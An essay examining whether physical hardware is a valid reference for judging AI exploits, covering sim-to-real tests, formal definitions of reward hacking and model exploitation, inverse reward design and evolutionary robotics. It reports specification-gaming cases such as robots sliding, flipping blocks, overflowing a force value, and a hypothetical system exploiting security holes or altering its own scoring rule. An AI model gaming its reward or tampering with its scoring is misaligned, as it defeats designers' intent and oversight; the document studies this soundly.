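# Whether the physical world is a privileged reference for judging AI exploits

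## What the sim-to-real test is and what it assumes about reality

The sim-to-real test checks whether behaviour that an AI system learned in a computer simulation still works on a physical machine. If it fails there, engineers commonly conclude that the system was exploiting an error in the simulator. If it works, they tend to accept it as a genuine solution, however odd it looks. The test is most common in robotics, where training on hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practice and starts from the observation that no simulator is perfect. Simulators simplify contact, friction, wear, batteries and much else, so a robot can score well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies".

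Using the physical machine this way assumes that it can show both where a simulator is wrong and whether a solution counts as what the designer wanted. The second assumption is much less obvious.

### A walking robot that slides

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a blog post from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

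The robot's *environment* is everything that determines what its actions lead to, what it observes and what score it gets, such as the simulated floor, gravity, the readings from its joints and the scoring rule. The *transition model* is the part of the environment that determines the next state, given the current state and the robot's action. The *reward* is the number the scoring rule produces, which for a walking task is typically something like distance covered. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. An *exploit* is a solution that scores well by relying on something the designer did not intend it to rely on.

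The definition of an exploit refers to the designer's intentions and not to the physical world, so there are two different grounds for calling the slide an exploit. The simulated floor may be wrong, and a real body with its legs folded under it would stay where it is. Or the floor may be accurate and the slide would work on any polished surface, but the designer wanted walking. A hardware trial can detect the first problem, but it can detect the second only if the score requires walking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the case to a simulator bug and report no hardware trial.

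### How the test runs

In its plain form the test has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the simulator until it scores well.
2. Run the same policy on the physical machine.
3. Compare the two scores.
4. Classify the policy: a large drop marks an exploit of the simulator, and a small drop or none marks a legitimate solution.

Aljalbout and colleagues use a formula to compare a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. Let J_M(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in an environment M, with later rewards counting for less. The *performance gap* of π is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The survey distinguishes this from the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulator and the physical system in how they move and in their sensor readings. A policy can still transfer well if the simulator is badly wrong only about situations the policy never gets into. Because the formula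 takes an absolute value, a policy that does better on the robot than in simulation also has a performance gap, though nobody would suspect it of exploiting the simulator.

Engineers do not always follow the four steps this neatly. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a training pipeline for humanoid robots that puts two more simulators, MuJoCo and Webots, between training and hardware. After a failure at any of these stages, including on the robot, the engineers can change the example motions, the range of random variation or the simulator's settings and train again, without having to decide whether the failed policy was an exploit.

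The comparison does not strictly need a robot. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies inside neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state, then tested the policies in a conventional, hand-built physics model. Every network that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. The *reference environment* is the one used to decide whether a solution counts as an exploit. It was the physics model in Singh's study and is the physical world in the sim-to-real test.

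Most of the difficulty lies in classification, and researchers sometimes classify a policy as an exploit without running it on hardware. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) reports on a robotic fish whose policy, left unconstrained in simulation, settled on a small, fast flutter. The water model does not account for earlier motion, so it does not distinguish this flutter from a large, slow stroke, and the team had fitted the model only to moderate strokes. The team interprets the flutter as an exploit but grants that its experiments do not prove the general point. It never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish and relied instead on knowing what the simulator left out. That is decent evidence, but of a different kind from a failed trial.

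A policy's failure on hardware can also be mistaken for evidence of an exploit. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation tasks, paired simulated episodes with real ones. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 only on the real robot. One of the policies, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes and 3 of 9 real ones. *SO-101 Bench* attributes the poor results on bin tasks mostly to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. This looks like an exploit by the four steps above, but the policies were relying on a heavy bin that the designers had put there. A drop in score shows that the two environments differ. Calling the policy an exploit also requires knowing what the difference was and whether the designer meant the policy to depend on it.

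### Three things that "reality is privileged" can mean

People who trust the test may be relying on any of three claims. The *diagnostic claim* is that reality reveals errors in simulators. The *intent claim* is that whatever works in reality was intended. The *stakes claim* is that reality matters most because the consequences occur there.

The best reason for the diagnostic claim comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that robots should consult their sensors instead of an internal symbolic description because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and containing every detail. Brooks was writing about how to build robots, but his reasoning also applies to simulators, because a simulator's errors are departures from the thing it simulates.

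*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines robot benchmark episodes in which a simulated robot put an object into a container and the object then flew out. In one episode, a can lying in a basket went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single step of the physics engine, PhysX, while the robot was not touching it. PhysX had calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between objects and thin container walls that were not touching, and had removed the overlap all at once. After the researchers reduced the threshold responsible, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. The ranking of five models in the repaired engine followed their ranking on a real robot.

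The simulator error here lowered the policy's success count, whereas an exploit would have raised it. Zhou and colleagues traced the error by replaying recorded episodes exactly and feeding the recorded positions to the engine's collision code. They used the real robots as corroboration. So the physical world can be the standard for what counts as an error even if a hardware trial is not the only way, or even the best way, to find it. Brooks himself added the condition that one has to sense the world "appropriately and often enough". A trial is only as informative as its *measurement channel*, the sensors, software and people that turn an outcome into a score.

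For the intent claim, the best argument starts from what simulators are for. A designer who wants a robot to cross a room builds a simulated room as a stand-in. If the physical robot then crosses the physical room, the thing the simulation stood for has happened, and it seems fussy to object to the manner. Designers also cannot list every acceptable manner in advance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and designs by simulated selection, includes a six-legged robot for which a team sought the fastest gait at every possible level of foot contact. The team assumed that zero contact for all six feet was impossible. The search returned a simulated robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. The collection files this under "legitimate solutions", and a rule that threw out everything unforeseen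 would have thrown it out too. (The same heading covers an electronic circuit that worked only on one physical chip at the temperature of one laboratory, a harder case.)

The argument fails, though, wherever the score leaves out part of what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Karl Sims, in 1994, rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, as towers also do in the physical world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego block. The designers wanted the arm to put the red block on top of a blue one, but it turned the red block upside down. A real arm could do the same and would get the same reward under that scoring rule. Both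 solutions could pass a sim-to-real test, though both are plainly exploits.

A weaker version of the intent claim still holds. Success on hardware rules out the possibility that a high score came from errors in the simulator's physics that favoured the policy, and to that extent it counts towards legitimacy. It doesn't show whether the policy does what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that desirable novelties and undesirable gaming lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

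The claim about stakes needs less defence. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy which depends on modelling errors can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The 2018 collection gives an example from 1997, when a researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design control software for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its stored value overflowed to zero, which the scoring rule treated as a very gentle stop. On a real carrier, that force would have wrecked the aircraft and probably killed the pilot.

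This claim is about which outcomes matter, and it doesn't imply that hardware is the right place to test for them. If anything, it is a reason to catch a policy like Feldt's before any physical trial.

One can hold any of these claims without the others. A team of physicists in the same collection searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at a single point. They rejected the result because it broke the laws of physics, though it threatened nobody, so they relied on the diagnostic claim without needing the stakes claim. Someone who accepts the stakes claim has good reason to reject the intent claim, since the more real consequences matter, the less sense it makes to approve a solution merely because it succeeds in the real world.

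### Two rival views

On one alternative view, physical reality is just another environment, with its own flaws for a policy to exploit. A well-known sentence from robotics sounds like this view. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in camera images using only rendered scenes, in which they randomly varied the textures, lighting and camera position. They hoped that with enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 webcam photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on the simulated training data.

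Tobin and colleagues were trying to train a detector that would work on real photographs, and they offered no theory of exploits. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) expresses the hope behind their method as P(φ_real) > 0, where φ stands for everything that varies between environments and P is the distribution of variations in training. Reality is then one point within the training range, but it is the point engineers care about, since they adjust the range according to how the policy performs there. The method is therefore compatible with treating reality as privileged.

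Krakovna and colleagues argue for the rival view in the DeepMind post. They say simulator exploits matter for deployed systems, despite the objection that the real world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction". The sliding robot's designer made a false assumption about simulated physics, and a designer can make the same sort of mistake about the real world. In their hypothetical example, the designer of a system that optimises real traffic assumes, probably without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently capable system finds some. They add that outside a sandbox the scoring rule is itself a physical object, stored on a computer or in somebody's head, where the system may be able to alter it.

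Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Finds A Way*, another paper Krakovna co-wrote. They distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, but admit that the boundary is fuzzy. They put simulator bugs under the same heading as a physical circuit that scored well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers. In their view, once a search process has access to the real world, anything that can influence its objective, including people, can become part of the environment it exploits.

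The parallel is limited because a simulator can be a bad copy, whereas the physical world is not a copy of anything and its laws contain no bugs. The faults in it lie in things people built for a purpose, such as routing software, sensors and scoring rules, and in designers' assumptions about them. This is enough to refute the intent claim, because a traffic system that exploits a security hole works in reality even though nobody intended it. It does not affect the diagnostic claim.

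The other alternative is to use *deployment conditions* as the reference: the hardware, sites, users, inputs and range of circumstances in which a system is meant to work, which engineering standards and law often spell out. On this view, "reality" is too vague a standard, because a laboratory bench and a wet factory floor are both physical, and a policy may pass on one and fail on the other. For example, the policies that failed with the light plastic bin in *SO-101 Bench* are inadequate if the eventual users own light bins. If those users own heavy ones, the simulator was closer to the job than the laboratory was, and policies that would have done what their designers wanted failed the hardware trial.

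## Formal definitions of exploitation and the reference each one needs

Theorists have defined exploitation precisely enough to prove when a designer can avoid it. Their definitions still depend on a choice of reference, which two of them leave out of the formula.

### Two rankings in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of *reward hacking*. The term covers cases where a system scores well on an imperfect reward, the *proxy*, and badly on the *true* reward, which captures what the designer cares about. The definition holds the transition model fixed and compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under each. The two are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

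J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders.

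Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, applied the same idea to simulators. They hold the reward fixed and compare two transition models, T and T′. *Model exploitation* is possible, relative to Π, if there are policies π and π′ in Π such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T belongs to a simulator and T′ to a robot, then π performs better than π′ in simulation but worse on the robot. When no such pair of policies exists, the two models are *unexploitable*.

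Both relations are symmetric, because swapping T with T′ and swapping the names of the two policies leaves the condition unchanged. The formula therefore establishes only that two models disagree about a pair of policies. Which model is wrong depends on the label "true". Bhamidipaty and colleagues give one model that label in their abstract, but it is not part of the mathematics.

Skalse and colleagues call the symmetry in their definition "counter-intuitive". They considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy reward rises, but this leads back to the same definition, because the step from π to π′ is already such a sequence. They illustrate the problem with a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Under their definition, this possibility makes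 the rewards hackable, although nobody would worry about it and training on dishes would be unlikely to produce it.

### A worked example with two physical sites

Suppose a robot carries parcels and can either slide along walls or keep clear of them. Robots trained in simulation have learned to slide along walls, but the scores here are invented. The reward rule is the same at every site, and the sites differ only in what happens when the robot touches a wall.

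| Policy | Simulator | Test laboratory | Warehouse with padded walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide along walls | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Keep clear of walls | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Applying the definition to each pair of sites gives:

- **Simulator and laboratory:** 10 > 8, but 3 < 7. The orders are opposite, so the pair is exploitable.
- **Simulator and warehouse:** 10 > 8 and 9 > 7. The orders agree, so on these two policies the pair is unexploitable.
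- **Laboratory and warehouse:** 3 < 7, but 9 > 7. The orders are opposite, so the pair is exploitable.

Sliding counts as an exploit of the simulator if the laboratory is the reference, but not if the warehouse is. An engineer who uses the warehouse as the reference will instead find fault with the laboratory, because a robot tuned there would learn to keep clear of walls and lose 2 points in the warehouse. Both sites are physical, so checking the policy in reality doesn't settle which reference is right.

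The warehouse result doesn't show that sliding was intended, either. The manager may hate the noise or the scuffs on the padding, and the reward rule may include neither. The definition takes the reward as given and depends only on whether changing the transition model changes the ranking.

### Why perfect agreement is out of reach

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is large, it is essentially impossible for a simulator to get the numbers somewhat wrong without ever reversing a ranking. Their theorem applies to any set with an *open subset*, which means that it contains some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the models rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

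The proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect its two scores. If a small change raises the score under one model and lowers it under the other, the two models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two models must rank all policies alike. This is because a policy's score is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and agreement between such functions on a small region implies agreement everywhere.

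The theorem still holds when attention is restricted to all policies within some fixed distance of the best score, however small that distance, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the matching result for rewards, but their proof relied on a policy's score being linear in the reward. The score isn't linear in the transition model, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a new argument, which gives the earlier theorem as a special case.

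The results for rewards and transition models differ when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a restatement of its ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem needs one more condition, easily met in practice, and that it has no counterpart for transition models. Their counterexample is rather harmless, though. It has three policies, one that always earns the reward, one that sometimes does and one that never does. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, and this lack of disagreement is the only reason the task has no interesting unexploitable pair of models.

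The theorem implies that for practically every simulator, some pair of policies ranks differently in simulation than on the robot, so finding such a pair in the sim-to-real test is no evidence that the simulator is unusually bad. The theorem also applies to two physical sites. Unless the ranking of all possible policies is the same in the laboratory and the warehouse, each site is an imperfect model of the other, and the problem remains when hardware replaces the simulator.

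Simulators can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. Training may not find that pair, and the difference in score may be too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards when they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Errors in physics and errors in the reward

Dharna and colleagues find the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments fuzzy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show formally that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation.

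The example can be rewritten with the laboratory as the true environment, its physics unchanged, and a new reward. For each combination of state and action, the new reward is how often the robot meets it when sliding minus how often it meets it when keeping clear, with later visits given less weight. This reward is positive for whatever sliding involves more of, such as wall contact, and negative for whatever it involves less of. Sliding must score higher under it, because the difference between the two policies' scores is a sum of squares. The original and new rewards therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders within the same physical setting. For these two policies, a robot misled by the simulator's walls is in the same position as a robot in the laboratory that is rewarded for touching the walls.

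A machine with two buttons shows why the reverse fails. One reward gives a point for each press of the left button, and the other gives a point for each press of the right. The rewards are hackable because always pressing left is best under one and worst under the other. But neither reward depends on what happens after a press, so a policy's score under either reward is the same in every transition model, and no error in the physics could reproduce the disagreement.

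This second result counts against the claim that whatever works in reality was intended. A sim-to-real test changes the transition model but keeps the reward. If the designer wanted right-hand presses but wrote a reward for left-hand ones, the policy will score exactly as well on any hardware as it did in simulation. The robot arm that flipped the red Lego block is a less extreme example.

### How much agreement is enough

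Since perfect agreement is unattainable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a relaxed version. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' scores differ by more than ε under each model. A designer can then ignore reversals in which the difference is small under either model.

They prove that ε-exploitation is impossible if the system doesn't look too far ahead. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Let δ measure the error of the simulator, as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any outcome of any single action. Then no pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

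H(ε, δ) = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, a tolerance equal to the most reward the system can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1 per cent allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101 steps, or about two seconds for a controller that acts fifty times a second. The bound is tight, meaning that for any longer horizon the guarantee fails for some models with that error.

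The relaxed definition counts a pair as exploitable only if both differences exceed ε, so an unexploitable pair can still allow a loss larger than ε. In the example with the walls, sliding scores 2 points higher in the simulator and 4 points lower in the laboratory. With ε = 2 the pair counts as unexploitable, though anyone who follows the simulator's ranking loses 4 points in the laboratory. The horizon condition gives better protection because, within the safe horizon, the two models' scores for any policy differ by at most ε. Following the simulator's ranking of two policies can therefore lose at most 2ε.

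A more serious difficulty is that δ ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose a physics engine and a robot are both deterministic, and the engine places the robot's foot one millimetre from where it really lands. If the model treats the two positions as different states, the engine assigns probability 1 to an outcome whose real probability is 0, so δ takes its maximum value of 1, the same as if the engine had put the foot in another room. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε steps, little more than one step. For an ordinary robot simulator, the theorem therefore explains why errors compound over time but offers very little assurance.

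Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that in continuous spaces it is often better to measure how far apart the predicted outcomes lie. They also ask what a simulator should match in the first place. The strictest standard is that every policy produces the same distribution of trajectories as in the real world, which they regard as infeasible for large problems. The weakest is that the best achievable score is the same, which they consider far too weak because two environments can share a best score and have entirely different best policies. They settle on matching the scores of all the policies of interest, and choose the simulator M̂ that solves

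min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π is the score of π and M is the real world. One can picture a game in which one player builds the simulator and an opponent looks for the policy whose score it gets most wrong. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this approach cut prediction error in the regions that mattered for the score by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

A simulator can satisfy this standard while leaving out much of reality. Dann and colleagues describe a room where a television shows static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the room badly but gets every policy's score right, so by their standard it is perfect. Agreement with reality therefore depends on the reward and on which part of reality is used as M. In the wall example, the largest error in the simulator's scores for the two policies is 7 points if M is the laboratory and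 1 point if M is the warehouse.

### The environment the designer had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts instead from the designer's expectations. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in the context for which the designer wrote it. In its example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, and if it follows the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

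*Inverse reward design* is the problem of working back from the reward she wrote to the one she meant. Its central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking of. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a trajectory ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and let a reward be a set of weights w on those features. Then

P(w_proxy | w_true, M_design) ∝ exp(β · E[w_true · φ(ξ)]),

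where M_design is the environment Alice had in mind, the average runs over the trajectories the robot would take there if it followed the proxy, and β expresses how competent a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each candidate for the true reward. Since M_design contains no lava, a reward that punishes lava heavily and a reward that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. Alice's choice is no evidence for one over the other, so the robot stays uncertain and can plan for the worst plausible case.

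Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps, with no lava in the design environment and 5 per cent lava in the test maps. Their robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. They also simulated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in the design environment but disagreed about lava, which one of them misidentified as the target. A robot that took the reward literally headed for the lava, while the cautious robot headed for a square that both sensors identified as the target. Every method did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

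The physical world has no special authority here. In Alice's story, her reward stops being a reliable guide in the physical world because that world contains something she never considered. Likewise, if the wall robot's designer was picturing padded walls, the lack of a penalty for scraping is no evidence about bare ones, and a robot in the laboratory should hesitate before sliding.

Of the approaches discussed here, this one comes closest to working out intent, because it calculates the true reward. But the calculation requires M_design, a range of candidate rewards, prior probabilities for them and a model of how designers make mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, likewise assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and has approximately optimised for it in a fixed training environment. If none of the candidates is close to the true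 reward, the method cannot find it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold.

M_design is harder to choose when the simulator has a bug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it the training environment but define it as the environment where the designer believes the robot will operate, and a bug makes these two different. Suppose the simulator's floor lets robots slide with their legs hooked together, and someone enters that simulator as M_design. The reward leads to sliding there, and the method assumes that designers pick rewards whose results they like, so it will treat the sliding as evidence that the designer wanted it. To get the right answer, one has to enter the floor the designer believed in, which exists only in the designer's head.

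### The behaviour of a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use existing behaviour as the reference. They object that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict because it counts almost every realistic proxy as hackable. They also want to exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. For example, training a chatbot on the negative of its true reward would make it worse, but that is hardly hacking.

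Their definition has two parts, both of which refer to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward, with some correlation r > 0, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

This definition is asymmetric, unlike the two at the start of this section, because the true reward R has its own place in the formula. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and likewise describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

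One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramp stayed stuck. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

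The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise policies for straying from familiar situations. Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be a policy's improvements over the base policy on the two rewards, each measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

Δ_true ≥ (1/r) · [Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the states and actions the policy visits have moved away from those of the base policy. With a penalty based on this bound, the true reward in the traffic simulator rose to about −1,150, twice as good as the base policy. The bound applies only to policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does. If the base policy never touches a wall, there is no guarantee about sliding.

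The definition allows more novelty than the remedy does. The six-legged robot's gait of walking on its elbows would not count as exploitation if it beat the base policy on the true reward, but a strong penalty for unfamiliar states might have kept the search from finding it.

To adapt the definition to the wall robot, one can treat the simulator's score as the proxy and the score at a physical site as the true reward. The verdict then depends on the choice of base policy as well as the choice of site. If the base policy is to keep clear of walls, which scores 7 at either site, sliding counts as hacking in the laboratory, where it scores 3, but is acceptable in the warehouse, where it scores 9. If the base policy is instead that of an old, clumsy robot that scores 2 in the laboratory, sliding is acceptable in the laboratory too.

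A base policy therefore sets a threshold, but the definition still needs a true reward, which need not come from the physical world. The paper's traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose cases all run in simulators. In another experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, so "true" here meant harder to fool than the proxy. They did not train a language model directly on the larger one, because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

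### The machine the programmer meant to build

One theory of exploits in computer security uses an abstraction as its standard. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien (2017) starts from the *intended finite-state machine*, an idealised description of the states a program should have and the rules for moving between them. The program running on a real computer is an attempt to imitate that machine. Dullien argues that one cannot define a software flaw without reference to what a flawless version would have been.

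A computer's memory can be in vastly more states than the intended machine has. Some represent intended states, and some are temporary steps between intended states. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*. In a weird state, the computer keeps applying the program's rules to data they were not designed for, and an attacker can steer it by choosing inputs. *Exploitation* means bringing the computer into a weird state and steering it to violate a security property of the intended machine. The security properties are part of the specification, and a malfunction that violates none of them is not an exploit.

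Dullien analyzes a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password. The security property is that nobody can obtain a secret with better odds than by guessing its password. The attacker may pause the program once and flip one bit of memory outside a few protected cells. One version of the server keeps its data in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next. The attacker stores and deletes some entries to arrange the memory, then flips a bit in one address so that it points one cell too far. The server now reads one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker submits that secret, the server deletes what it treats as the matching entry, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret. A second version keeps its data in a plain table, and Dullien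 proves that flipping a bit there gives the attacker no significant advantage.

Human error is probably the most common source of weird states, according to Dullien, but hardware faults also cause them. The best-known example is Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that attackers have used to flip bits and take control of computers. A Rowhammer attack works on the physical machine but is impossible in the idealised one, where memory keeps its contents. It would therefore wrongly count as legitimate under the sim-to-real test, which treats success on hardware as proof of legitimacy. Security engineers worry more about an attack that works on real hardware than about one that works only on paper.

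The intended machine determines what counts as an exploit only if somebody has specified it. Dullien concedes that programmers often work from a very incomplete specification, or from none. One can state the essential property of a password server in a line, but nobody has a comparable definition of walking or of moving parcels acceptably. For most robots, this standard therefore presupposes the definition that is in dispute.

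Dullien's theory does, however, help explain why physical reality seems like the natural judge of simulators. A simulator is a program that its programmers meant to imitate a physical system. When the braking force in Feldt's aircraft simulation overflowed to zero, the program entered a state that corresponded to nothing on a real carrier. Reality was the right standard there because the simulator's specification was to behave like the carrier. But a memory chip's specification is to keep its bits, and when a real chip fails to do so, engineers say the chip is wrong.

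## Experiments that compare simulators with physical robots

The best support for the diagnostic claim, that reality reveals errors in simulators, comes from running the same policies in a simulator and on a robot. Roboticists were already doing this in the early 1990s. In the more useful studies, researchers also work out why the two results differ.

### Early studies of the reality gap

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported an experiment with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved and built a simulator from the measurements. In the simulator, they evolved small neural networks, by repeated selection and mutation, to steer the robot around obstacles or towards a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times at each of three levels of random noise: none, the level measured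 on the robot, and double that level. They ran the evolved networks on the real Khepera and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The averages for the two tasks were 8.0 and 7.8 with the measured level of noise, and between 5.4 and 6.8 with no noise or double noise.

The scores are subjective, but the team traced two of the failures to a feature of the simulator that the network relied on and the real robot lacked. One network from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. A real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, and because this network was blind on one side, the robot ended up hitting things. A light-seeking network from the noisiest simulator relied on noise to move forward. When the robot faced the lamp, its two light sensors gave readings slightly too weak to drive it forward, but in simulation random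 noise kept pushing them over the threshold. The real Khepera had less noise, so the network made it jitter from side to side and occasionally back away into the rear wall.

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) turned this kind of observation into a method. *Base set aspects* of a simulator correspond to real interactions between the robot and its surroundings, such as an infrared sensor's response to a nearby wall. *Implementation aspects* have no basis in reality and exist only because a program must return some value in every situation. A policy should transfer if it depends only on base set aspects and tolerates small errors in them. A policy that depends on implementation aspects will probably fail, though it could succeed by luck, because those aspects "may or may not be true of the real world".

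The designer varies the implementation aspects at random from one trial to the next, so that no policy can score reliably by using them. They also vary the base set aspects slightly, so that policies have to cope with errors. The variation has to come between trials because a policy can rely on noise that is present in every trial, as the jittering light-seeker did.

Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. The Khepera passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. After a set distance, the simulator moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, without modelling the junction. It returned arbitrary sensor readings for the part of the wall where the real maze has an opening. An evolved network still succeeded in all 60 trials in a physical maze. Twenty of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than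 any in the simulator.

Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did the task, without comparing its real behaviour to its simulated behaviour. This criterion tests the policy, whereas comparing scores mainly tests the simulator. Jakobi also saw an advantage in leaving so much out of the simulator. Evolution on a real robot can exploit any feature of its surroundings, including ones nobody has thought of, but a minimal simulator restricts reliable policies to using features the designer chose. In that respect, Jakobi's crude simulator reflected the designer's intentions better than the physical maze did.

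The *transferability approach*, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed around 2012, uses the robot for a different purpose. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain it in *Crossing the Reality Gap* with a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers and whose score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gait found in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425. Because the gait depended on only two numbers, the team could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both.

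Mouret and colleagues concluded that the simulator was accurate for some gaits and not for others. It was least accurate for gaits that depended on slipping feet or often left the robot off balance. Engineers usually know such weak points and avoid relying on them, but nothing makes a search algorithm avoid them. The team therefore added a *transferability function*, which estimates how closely simulation and reality will agree for a given gait. Their program learned this function from about ten trials on the robot and searched for gaits that had both a long simulated distance and a high estimated transferability. The gaits it found performed almost identically in simulation and on the robot, and they beat those from every other method the team tried on the robot.

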